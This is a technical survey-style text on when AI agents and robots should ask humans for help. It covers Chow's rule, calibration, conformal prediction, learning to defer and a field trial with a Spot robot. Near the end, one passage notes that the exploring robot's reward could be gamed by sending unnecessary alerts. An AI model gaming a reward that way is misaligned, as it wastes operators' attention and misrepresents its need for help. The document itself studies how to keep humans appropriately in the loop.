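If designers can put a price on mistakes and requests, the threshold follows from the two prices. Suppose a mistake costs 100 points and a request costs 5. If p is the probability that the agent's action is wrong, acting alone has an expected cost of 100p, while asking costs 5 in any case. Asking is cheaper when

100p > 5, or p > 5/100 = 5%

The robot should therefore act alone only if it is at least 95% sure. This is Chow's rule, from work on rejecting uncertain cases in classification. It assumes that the expert is always right, so an expert who also makes mistakes requires a different comparison. For the box that may hold laboratory samples worth 5,000 points, the threshold for doubt is 5/5,000, or 0.1%.

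Chow's rule needs a real probability, so poor calibration leads directly to bad decisions. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a mistake and 5 for a request. If the agent estimates a 3% chance of error and the true chance is 15%, it acts alone and takes an expected penalty of 15 points instead of 5. If it estimates 8% and the true chance is 2%, it asks, taking a 5-point penalty to avoid an expected penalty of 2. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proves that, at a threshold where acting and asking have the same expected penalty, the average excess penalty is at most the penalty for a mistake times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. With an average gap of 4 percentage points, that is at most 4 points per decision.

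The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be much larger. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, got 73% of decisions right on familiar kinds of task but only 18% on bank customers' messages with 77 possible topics, where the gap averaged 47 percentage points. Further training and temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a fitted constant before softmax, reduced the average gap across nine changed test sets from 29 points to 9. A 9-point gap is still too large for a rule that asks a human when the chance of error reaches 5%.

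### False alarms when mistakes are rare

Many agents have no reliable estimate of their probability of error, only a detector that flags some decisions as doubtful. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and the detector flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the correct ones. The agent then asks a human about 80 wrong decisions and 990 correct ones, so only 7.5% of its requests concern a real mistake.

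This happens because the correct decisions outnumber the wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces most of the requests. An operator may well conclude that the detector is useless. At the prices above it is still worth having, because 7.5% is more than 5%:

| Policy | Requests | Mistakes left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Ask when the detector flags | 1,070 | 20 | 7,350 |
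| Ask at random, same ask rate | 1,070 | 89 | 14,280 |
| Always ask | 10,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

If more training halves the agent's mistakes to 50 while the detector stays the same, the agent makes 40 useful requests and 995 needless ones, so only 3.9% of its requests concern a real mistake. It loses 6,175 points in total, compared with 5,000 for an agent that never asks. The designers would have to raise the threshold as the agent improves. Cutting the false alarm rate matters most. In the original example, a rate of 1% instead of 10% would leave 179 requests, 45% of them about real mistakes.

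### A threshold with a guaranteed success rate

Conformal prediction, the statistical method behind the cut-off in UPS, turns a model's unreliable confidence into a guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced its use for robots that plan with a language model. In their system, KnowNo, the language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. To set the threshold, the designers proceed as follows:

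1. They collect N example situations, 400 in the experiments, and a person marks the right option in each.
2. For each example, they compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate ε and sort the scores from low to high. The cut-off q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For ε = 15%, that is position 341.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
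5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose q is 0.70, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30. Someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The model gives the plastic bowl 0.52 and the metal bowl 0.38. Both are above 0.30, so the robot keeps both options and asks which bowl the person meant.

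The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because it comes from counting. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places when all the scores are ranked together. The robot keeps the right option if that score is among the lowest 341, which has a probability of 341/401, or about 85%.

The 85% is an average over possible sets of examples. With 400 examples, about one set in a hundred would give a true rate of 81% or lower, so Ren and colleagues tighten the cut-off until the target holds for 99% of possible sets.

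For tasks with several steps, each example's score is one minus the lowest probability the model gave the right action at any step. A three-step task with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 gets a score of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The resulting cut-off applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task. With a separate 85% guarantee for each step, three independent steps would all succeed only 61% of the time.

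Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simple rule that adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a chosen level. They tuned this rule to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

| Task and target | Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
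| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | none |

KnowNo's plans met the target in both tasks. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than planned because the guarantee covers the choice of action but not whether the arm carries it out. The guarantee also assumes that people answer faithfully.

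The study didn't compare KnowNo with asking at random, but the kitchen results allow an estimate. Without help, the robot planned correctly in 62% of tasks. If it asked at random in 67% of them, and a person always supplied the right action, it would reach 62% + 0.67 × 38% = 87%, the same as KnowNo. The comparison is slightly unfair to KnowNo because its helper could only choose from the options the robot had kept and otherwise stopped the task. Even so, a guaranteed success rate doesn't show that the robot asks about the right decisions.

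With conformal prediction, poor calibration leads to more requests for help instead of more failures. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E over A and B, plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the ask rate rose from 67% to 86%. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) tested a small model that gave high confidence to wrong actions in a simulated grid world. To reach 95%, the planner had to keep all six possible actions at every step, so it asked every time. Ordinary training on the task reduced the ask rate to 12.7%. Adding a penalty for wrong options that stayed in the set alongside the right one reduced it to 9.7%.

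The guarantee does not limit the error rate on the decisions the agent makes alone. Suppose the robot keeps the right option in 900 of 1,000 decisions, as a 90% target requires. If it acts alone in 500 of them, and 90 of the 100 failures are among those 500, 18% of the decisions it makes alone are wrong.

### When conditions change after calibration

The counting argument requires the examples and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. Robot data often violates this condition. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that successive readings from a robot resemble each other, and that wear, drifting sensors and different operators shift the data over time. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating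 the control policy can also alter the scores and invalidate the guarantee. An agent that learns from the expert's answers would therefore need a new calibration after each update.

A small change in conditions lowers the guaranteed rate only slightly. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the rate falls by at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If one delivery in ten is now of a new kind and the rest are as before, this distance is at most 0.1, so a guaranteed rate of 85% falls to no lower than 75%.

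Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, tested how well a robot arm in a toy kitchen recognised when it needed help. They set conformal thresholds on the entropy of the robot's outputs so that it would miss at most 20% of the steps where it needed help. It missed 18% under the original conditions and 25% when objects were moved or replaced by unfamiliar ones. Even under the original conditions, only 32% of its requests came at steps where it needed help. Requests from a small network trained on steps that people had labelled were much more accurate at first. Of these, 80% came when the robot needed help, though the network missed 22% of the steps where it did. After the change, the network missed 57%. The conformal thresholds lost less sensitivity, but only by making the robot ask very often.

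Some changes do no harm. When Wang and colleagues tested their planners in a smaller grid with cars, cones and fire hydrants, without recalibrating, the one with ordinary training still reached 95.1% and the other 98.1%. Designers can't tell from the theory in advance which kind of change they will face, so researchers have developed several fixes.

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes one repair, which is to give more weight to the examples that resemble current conditions. If night deliveries made up 10% of the examples but are now 50% of the work, each night example gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each day example 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. This works if only the mix of situations has changed and the right action in each is unchanged. It cannot help with plastic sheeting if none of the examples include it. If conditions change gradually, designers can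 instead give more weight to recent examples.

Another repair adjusts the permitted failure rate during use. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), the update is

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + η·(ε − missₜ)

Here ε is the target, η sets the size of each adjustment, and missₜ is 1 if the right option was not in the set and 0 otherwise. With a target of 15% and η = 0.02, every miss lowers the allowed error rate for the next set by 0.017, so the robot keeps more options, and every success raises it by 0.003. These adjustments balance when 15% of the sets miss. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes the need to know how large the distribution shift is.

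The update needs the right answer after every decision, but an agent usually learns it only when it asks. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the method to cases where a person gives feedback only some of the time. The update can also overreact. *CoCoNav* (2026) tested it on a robot moving through simulated crowds that behaved differently from the crowds used for calibration. The safety margins repeatedly grew without limit, and the robot succeeded in only 20% of runs. With either of two alternatives borrowed from control engineering, the margins stayed bounded and the robot succeeded in every run. With unlimited margins, an agent that asks for help would ask at every step.

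*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) avoids the need for new answers by having the model label the new examples itself. Allowing for the model's uncertainty about those labels recovers some of the lost coverage in image recognition tests, but it also makes the prediction sets larger, so a robot would ask more often.

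Saeed and colleagues instead calibrate the threshold to limit the error rate among the decisions the model makes alone. They try thresholds from strict to lenient on labelled data and stop at the first one for which they can't be 90% confident that the error rate is below the target. They also replace the highest probability with a learned score that combines that probability with the entropy, the margin and the number of options. The table shows results for a 10% error target in 27 tests (nine changed test sets with three training runs each).

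| Rule | Over target, 0.6B model | Over target, 4B model | Decided alone, 0.6B | Decided alone, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 | 54% | 74% |
| Highest probability, tested threshold | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 | 43% | 56% |
| Learned score, tested threshold | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 | 38% | 56% |

The learned score kept to the target more often, but no method can guarantee this under a change that nobody has seen. A stricter target soon becomes impractical. At 5%, rules that tested thresholds only on familiar data usually found none that passed, so the model handed over nearly everything. No threshold can solve the smaller model's problem on two of the changed test sets, where even the 5% of decisions it was most confident about were wrong 30–60% of the time.

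### When waiting is better than asking

Chow's rule compares asking with acting, but an agent in the middle of a task can also continue for a step and decide later. Shaikh analyses this choice for a small language model that can, partway through writing an answer, hand the question to a stronger model rather than to a person.

After each token, the small model uses a signal, such as the entropy of the token probabilities, to update B, the probability that its finished answer will be correct. The designers learn how much more common each value of the signal is in right answers than in wrong ones from earlier answers already known to be right or wrong. If B is 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A value that is twice as common in right answers doubles the odds to 3 to 1 and raises B to 75%.

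Let L be the cost of a wrong answer, γ the cost of handing over, κ the cost of each further token and q the stronger model's chance of being right. With n tokens left, handing over now costs γ + (1 − q)L on average, and finishing alone costs nκ + (1 − B)L. Handing over is cheaper if

B < q − γ/L + nκ/L

This is the one-step threshold. When no tokens are left and the stronger model is always right, the threshold becomes Chow's rule. In Shaikh's simulation, with costs multiplied by 100 for readability, L is 100, γ is 15, κ is 0.2 and q is 0.9. Each answer has 40 tokens, so the threshold falls from 0.828 after the first token to 0.75 after the last.

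The one-step threshold doesn't account for the possibility of handing over later. Suppose B is 0.6 and one token remains. Handing over costs 15 + 10 = 25, and finishing alone has an expected cost of 40.2, so the model hands over under the one-step rule. But suppose the last token will move B to 0.95 or 0.25 with equal probability. In the first case the model keeps its answer, at an expected cost of 5, and in the second it hands over, at a cost of 25. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 + ½ × 5 + ½ × 25 = 15.2, almost 10 less than handing over at once. The average of B is still 0.6, but waiting lets the model hand over only if B falls.

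The *optimal-stopping threshold* includes this benefit. It comes from working backwards from the last token, where there is nothing left to wait for. At each earlier token, the cost V is the smaller of two options:

Vₜ(B) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, κ + the average of Vₜ₊₁}

With the simulation's costs, this threshold rises only from 0.02 to 0.08 before the last token, where it jumps to 0.75, so the model hands over early only if it is almost certain to fail. If each token costs ten times as much, the best policy is to hand over immediately. For a robot, waiting also has to be safe. A language model can discard a half-written answer, but a robot that keeps driving to learn more about the plastic sheeting may hit someone hidden behind the sheeting.

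Shaikh simulated 40,000 questions. The total cost in the table includes the cost of wrong answers.

| Policy | Correct | Total cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.1% | 47.9 |
| Stronger model alone | 90.1% | 24.9 |
| One-step threshold | 93.4% | 19.5 |
| Finish the answer, then decide | 95.9% | 18.1 |
| Constant threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 15.3 |
| Optimal-stopping threshold | 96.0% | 15.1 |

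The one-step rule handed over 68% of the questions, most of them after a single token, while optimal stopping handed over 40%. A constant threshold did almost as well as optimal stopping once Shaikh tuned it. The mixed policies did better than the stronger model partly because the simulation assumes that model has the same 90% chance of answering every question correctly. In practice, questions the small model gets wrong are often hard for the stronger one too.

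Poor calibration is especially damaging here because it makes the agent ask less often when help matters most. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing answers the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of questions handed over fell from 47% to 37%. Correcting the average confidence is not enough if the errors vary over the task, as they did in the forecasts Lin and colleagues measured. Shaikh recommends recalibrating the estimate separately at each step.

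The test on real models used 257 short programming tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 62.3% of them, and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 80.9%. The larger model could fix only 54 of the smaller one's 97 failures. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the smaller model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Handing over the same share at random would give about 62.3% + 0.37 × 18.6% = 69.2%, so the timing added about five percentage points.

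Stopping early also reduced token use. The pair generated 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone, while a policy that always finished the answer first needed 41% more to solve 75% of the tasks. These figures count tokens from both models equally, although each token from the larger model takes several times as much computation. The test did not include the optimal-stopping threshold, so that threshold's advantage over a tuned constant has been measured only in simulation.

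## Comparing what the human and the agent would each achieve

Handing over a doubtful decision helps only if the recipient is likely to do better. In Shaikh's programming test, the larger model could not fix many of the smaller one's failures, so handing those over gained nothing. The agent therefore needs to estimate the expert's error rate as well as its own.

The delivery robot faces two decisions, with the penalties used for Chow's rule, 100 points for a mistake and 5 for a request. In case A, it must read a smudged label, and the operator sees the same blurred camera image. In case B, it must judge whether a glass door is open, which people find easy.

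| | Robot errs | Operator errs | Cost of acting alone | Cost of asking | Effect of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: smudged label | 40% | 38% | 40 | 5 + 38 = 43 | Loses 3 |
| Case B: glass door | 15% | 2% | 15 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Gains 8 |

The robot should ask only in case B, even though it is much less certain in case A. Under Chow's rule it would ask in both, because the rule assumes that the operator is always right. If the robot faced ten decisions of each kind and could make ten requests, choosing by doubt score would use all ten on labels and lose 30 points, while using them on doors would gain 80. With these point values, a request is worthwhile if the robot's error rate is more than 5 percentage points above the operator's.

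*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the rule for when requests carry no penalty and all mistakes are equally bad. The model should defer if the human's probability of being right is higher than the model's confidence in its best answer. The paper also raises the question of how a human could outperform a model that knows the true probabilities. One way is to have information the model lacks, such as a screen showing where the lift is.

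### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, in which a system learns from examples how its decisions compare with a human's. The paper describes a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A classifier with a reject option would pass these cases to a doctor because it is uncertain about them, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should make the prediction itself.

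Their training objective covers the whole system. For each example i, let sᵢ be 1 if the system defers and 0 if the model answers. The total loss is

L = Σ [(1 − sᵢ)·ℓ(yᵢ, model's answer) + sᵢ·ℓ(yᵢ, human's answer) + sᵢ·γ]

Here yᵢ is the correct answer, ℓ is the loss from a wrong or poor answer, and γ is the penalty for a request. If the human's loss is the same on every example, it combines with γ into one constant, and the formula becomes the one for the older method, a classifier with a reject option.

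One network predicts the answer and another outputs the probability of deferring to a human. Because they train together, the first can be less accurate on cases that the second defers.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on health insurance records and on criminal records, where the task was to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They had no decisions by real judges or doctors, so a second program with extra information stood in for the human. In one test, they flipped 30% of the stand-in's answers about younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best combination of the two still did better than either alone. It deferred more often on older defendants, where the stand-in was reliable. With an ordinary reject option, the first 10% of cases passed to the stand-in helped little more than the last 10%, much as if the cases had been chosen at random.

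The extra information about defendants was whether they later committed a violent crime. This partly reveals the answer, and no judge could know it in advance, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much real courts would benefit.

### One network for the answer and the deferral

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split the system into a *classifier*, which gives an answer, and a *rejector*, which sends the case to the expert or keeps it. A single network can do both jobs. It has one output for each possible answer and one for deferring, and softmax turns them all into probabilities. The loss on an example with correct answer y is

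−ln p(y) − [1 if the expert is right, otherwise 0]·ln p(defer)

Let h be the expert's chance of being right on this kind of case. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training leads to

p(answer) = P(answer is right) / (1 + h)

p(defer) = h / (1 + h)

Both outputs have the same denominator, so the larger one belongs to whichever side is more likely to be right. In case A, the robot's best answer gets 0.60/1.62 = 0.37 and deferring gets 0.62/1.62 = 0.38. The network defers despite the small difference because this version doesn't penalize requests. Designers can add a penalty to the expert's loss.

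An alternative is to train one network to answer and another to predict whether the expert is right, then compare their confidence. This leads to the same rule if both networks are good enough, but a limited classifier may waste capacity on cases the expert handles well. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of data and a classifier that can draw only one straight boundary. If the classifier is trained alone, its boundary is a compromise between the groups and may suit neither. Training it together with the rejector, which decides when to defer to the expert, allows it to fit the group that the expert finds hard.

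In 200 simulated versions of this problem, joint training was more accurate than training separate networks by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1). The advantage appeared only when the classifier ignored examples that the expert got right, and not in the other two settings tested.

In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average online worker by drawing from real workers' labels for 10,000 photographs in ten categories. They used half of these photographs to train a model to predict the worker's mistakes, then applied it to 50,000 others that had no worker labels. The simulated worker was right 95.2% of the time, the jointly trained system 96.3%, and the system with separate networks 95.1%.

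The joint system also deferred on 48% of images, compared with 21% for the separate networks. If a mistake loses 100 points and a request loses 5, the joint system would lose 3.7 + 2.4 = 6.1 points per image, slightly more than the separate networks' 4.9 + 1.0 = 5.9. The training did not penalize requests, so this does not show that joint training is worse, but a more accurate deferral system is not necessarily a better one.

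Combining a model with a fair expert can also make the results less fair than the model's alone. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets. The gap for a simulated expert was 3 points. When the system decided whether to defer to the expert by comparing the classifier's confidence with the expert's, the gap grew to 45 points.

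### The need for data on the expert's decisions

Learning to defer needs examples that show both the correct answer and what the expert decided. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) use online fraud detection to explain why such examples are hard to get. Analysts may have time to review only 5% of purchases, so nobody knows what they would have decided about the rest.

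The missing cases are not a random selection either. If a system already sends uncertain purchases to analysts, its records show how the analysts do on hard cases but not on easy ones. A program that fills in the missing decisions, as in the photograph experiment, then has to extrapolate to cases unlike its examples. Designers face the same problem whenever they want to retrain a deferral system that is already in use. Sending a small share of cases to the expert at random would keep the records representative, so random asking is useful even for an agent with a better rule.

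In some tasks, the decision also prevents anyone from learning the correct answer. If an analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. Joint training adds another risk, because a classifier that was not trained to handle the deferred cases cannot take them over when the analysts are away.

A system that considers one case at a time may also give every case to the best analyst. Leitão and colleagues say these methods overlook how much work each analyst can handle. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses this problem for language models that defer to experts. The system learns when to defer while it is running, and the penalty for deferring depends on how busy the experts are.

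None of these methods suits the setting that Danesh and colleagues study, where the agent has no contact with the expert before the test. Without data on the expert, the agent can estimate only what it would achieve itself.

### When a deferral changes what comes next

Today's treatment affects a patient's condition tomorrow, whereas labelling a photograph doesn't change the photograph. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) presents SLTD, a method for tasks where decisions have such later effects. It uses a fixed trained policy, an expert's policy and past records to compare deferring now with waiting one more step. In both cases, the deferral rule decides who acts later.

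The calculation uses *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the last step. Suppose the score is 10 points if the patient ends up stable and 3 if the patient ends up in a crisis. One step earlier, the patient is still well, but the trained policy's treatment leads to a crisis 40% of the time and the expert's 10% of the time. Deferring to the expert subtracts 1 point.

Trained policy: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2

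Expert: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 − 1 = 8.3

SLTD defers, although nothing has gone wrong yet. A method that uses only the immediate reward scores the two treatments equally and does not defer. After choosing what to do at this step, SLTD uses the result to evaluate the previous step, and repeats this back to the first step.

The records give only estimates of the probabilities. If 4 out of 10 patients had a crisis after a treatment, the true rate could easily be 25% or 55%, but if 400 out of 1,000 did, it is probably between 37% and 43%. SLTD represents this uncertainty with a *Bayesian model*, which gives a probability to each possible set of rates. It draws many sets from the model, repeats the calculation for each one, and finds the share in which deferring gives the better result. If that share is above a safety threshold, it defers. The model has separate rates for each time step because a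 patient's response to treatment can change.

The expert can also use the method to see why the outcome is uncertain. In one example from a diabetes simulator, uncertainty about the model made up only 34 of a total variance of 3,418. The rest came from chance, which more data would not reduce.

Joshi and colleagues tested SLTD on that simulator, gradually changing each patient's characteristics, and on the records of 32,960 people with HIV. In the HIV studies, they examined when to switch from the trained policy's treatment to a second-line therapy, or to a different first-line therapy for another subtype of the virus. The table gives the average total reward, excluding the penalty for deferrals, with the ask rate in brackets.

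| Method | Diabetes | HIV, second-line therapy | HIV, other subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert policy alone | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| SLTD | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| SLTD, immediate reward only | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
| Method of Madras and colleagues | 35.4 (33%) | 3.3 (40%) | 5.0 (36%) |
| Method of Mozannar and Sontag | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |

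Looking ahead made a large difference for HIV, where drug resistance develops over years, but almost none for diabetes, where insulin acts quickly. In the second-line study, SLTD's lead over the expert policy was within the margin of error, but SLTD needed that policy for only a third of the decisions.

The "experts" were computed policies, medical guidelines and a therapy that clinicians had suggested, so no human made decisions during the tests. The comparison also did not include an agent that asks the expert at random.

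### A price for each change of control

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, added another cost that matters in a sequence. Their method minimises the sum, over all steps, of

cost of what happens + cost of the party in control + cost of switching, if control has changed

When switching control carries a penalty, the best decision depends on who is already in control. Suppose a human driver outscores the machine by 1 point per step in heavy traffic, after subtracting a penalty for using the driver's attention, and each switch loses 3 points. Giving the driver control and taking it back loses 6 points, so it is worthwhile only if the heavy traffic lasts more than six steps. If the driver is already in control and the road clears for two steps, the machine should not take over.

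The method has two layers. In the first, the system chooses who acts, and that party picks an action. The second covers how the road and traffic respond. The driver's habits and the traffic's behaviour are unknown at first, so the system estimates each from observations. Where it has few observations, it uses the most favourable plausible values, which leads it to try unfamiliar options. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that the total performance shortfall relative to the best switching rule grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Taking four times as many steps therefore roughly doubles the total shortfall, and the average shortfall per step approaches zero.

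In a simulated three-lane road, the system learned to use the machine in light traffic and the human in heavy traffic, and it switched more often when switching and human control carried no penalty. It did about as well as a standard learning algorithm with one driver, but much better than that algorithm with ten different drivers, because its two layers let it apply what it had learned about the traffic to every driver while keeping a separate estimate for each.

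The drivers were simulated, and the single-driver experiment ran for 20,000 trips of ten steps, far more than a person could supply. The method also assumes that people drive the same way no matter how often control switches between them and the agent.

### Asking as an extra action

Designers can also add "ask" to the agent's list of actions, attach a penalty to it and train the agent with reinforcement learning. The agent then estimates the value of asking in the same way as the value of any other action, such as turning left. The penalty is hard to choose, and training can require many calls to an expert. Singi and colleagues needed roughly 70,000 to train each such agent. If the penalty is too high, the agent may learn never to ask. Trinh and colleagues built a gate into the reward to prevent this when they trained a model on the HiL-Bench tasks.

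*PACT* (2026) uses a simple reward table for a robot assistant, where c is the cost of a question:

| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 − c | −c |
| Don't ask | −1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that a question is needed. Asking is worth p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c on average, and not asking is worth −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. The robot should therefore ask if

p > (1 + c) / 3

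For c = 0.2, the limit is 40%. At c = 0 it is still 33%, because an agent that asks unnecessarily loses the point it would have earned by acting correctly alone. The ask rate therefore depends on the other rewards in the table as well as on the stated cost. *PACT* also needs training examples that show whether each question was necessary.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, avoid most of the trial and error. They record an agent's attempts while it gets help at random moments, and estimate how each situation develops with and without help. The agent earns 1 for success and loses r for each request. Its expected return is S − r·M, where S is the chance of success and M is the expected number of requests, so it should ask if

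extra chance of success > r × extra requests

The extra requests include any the agent makes later. With r = 0.1, help that raises the chance of success from 50% to 70% is worthwhile if it adds one request in total, but not if the agent needs two more afterwards. Dynamic programming finds the best rule for any r within minutes, so designers can adjust r until the expected number of requests is within their limit. They then train a language model to follow the rule in new situations.

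The tests used a simulated household in which people gave vague instructions and sometimes moved things. A small language model acted, and a better one helped.

| Rule | Tasks completed | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 30.0% | 0 |
| Ask when the task looks difficult | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Ask at random | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| Planned requests | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Help at every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

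There were only 40 test tasks. Random asking beat the difficulty threshold by two tasks, and planned requests beat random asking by six. Min and colleagues found that the threshold did poorly because a single step of help made the task look easier, so the agent took over again, and the difficulty soon rose back above the threshold. The agent kept alternating with its helper without getting out of trouble. On simpler tasks, a threshold that triggered more requests did better than random asking, but it used about twice as many. The helpers were other models or search programs, which do not tire or mind interruptions.

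Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, account for changes in the expert's accuracy as the workload grows. Their system, FALCON, classifies a stream of images and counts how many it has deferred. In one of their simulated fatigue curves, the expert starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% and then declines towards 70%. Suppose a mistake loses 100 points, a request loses 5, and the model has a 25% chance of misclassifying an image. Asking the expert at a 10% error rate then gains 10 points on average compared with letting the model decide, while asking at a 30% error rate loses 10.

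Each deferral also makes the expert less reliable for later images, so FALCON has to plan ahead. Designers set a range for the share of images that go to the expert, and training raises or lowers the penalty on deferrals until the share falls within it. FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods that deferred equally often. The experts in these tests were all simulated, and their fatigue followed curves the researchers chose.

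### A robot that learns when help will pay

Jiang and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's science agency, used real people to test a learned comparison. Their exploring robot can either carry on or alert the operator, who can then set a waypoint for it to drive to.

The robot's policy came from offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data instead of new trials. The recordings covered 134 exploration runs in simulated tunnels. The researchers added interventions from a model of human operators, fitted to data from 27 people, and obtained more than 99,000 training sequences. A network trained offline can overestimate the value of actions that rarely occur in the data, because it never tries them. The researchers therefore used conservative Q-learning, which penalises high values for such actions.

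The network receives a map of nearby obstacles and the recent history of the robot's movement, progress and alerts. It has three sets of outputs:

- the values of alerting the operator and of carrying on
- the progress to expect if the robot carries on alone, from 0 to 1
- the progress to expect after a human intervention, also from 0 to 1

Only the first set determines whether the robot sends an alert. The two predictors share most of the network with it, so training them pushes the network to represent what matters for the comparison. One predictor's training targets come from the recorded progress during stretches without human waypoints, and the other's come from the recorded growth in explored area after interventions.

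The robot earns 1 point for each step on which the explored area grows and loses 1 otherwise. If an alert leads to an intervention and the area grows by Δ square metres, the reward is

1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The reward is about 6 for a tiny gain and almost 11 for a gain of 5 square metres. If the intervention brings no progress, the robot loses 1. When the operator ignores an alert, the robot loses 1 if it moves on anyway and gains 1 if it remains stuck.

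The reward counts the area gained after an intervention, even if the robot would have explored it alone, so a policy could earn reward by sending unnecessary alerts. To check whether interventions actually helped, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without one, and found the advantage of 7.7 square metres mentioned earlier.

They also compared the policy with simpler ones in 100 simulated runs, half with expert-like operators and half with novice-like ones. One, the score rule, sends an alert if predicted progress is below 0.2 without help and above 0.2 after help. Another, LinUCB, learns from the same data but does not plan ahead.

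| Explored area (m²) | Expert-like operators | Novice-like operators |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 199.0 | 189.7 |
| Score rule | 218.6 | 205.4 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 205.8 |
| Learned policy without predictors | 220.2 | 198.6 |
| Learned policy with both predictors | 232.0 | 217.0 |

Reinforcement learning without the predictors explored less than LinUCB, so planning ahead alone was not enough. With novice-like operators, adding only the predictor of the robot's own progress raised the explored area to 215.9, nearly the full improvement, while adding only the predictor of helpfulness raised it to 203.8.

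### The trial with 20 operators

The field trial, with a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, compared the three kinds of session described earlier. The 20 operators did them in random order while also checking object detections. An alert counted as successful if the operator intervened and the robot then made measurable progress before the next alert or the end of the session. The table gives averages, with p-values for the difference between the conditions.

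| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 | < 0.001 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 | 0.042 |
| Successful alerts | none | 47% | 63% | 0.048 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 | < 0.001 |
| Recovery time after an alert (s) | none | 14.0 | 11.0 | 0.056 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 | 0.331 |
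| Usefulness of alerts | none | 5.21 | 5.29 | 0.850 |

The results for area and workload are the strongest. The p-values for the number and success of alerts are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with so many measures, one or two could fall below it by chance. Recovery was three seconds faster with learned requests, but this difference was not statistically significant.

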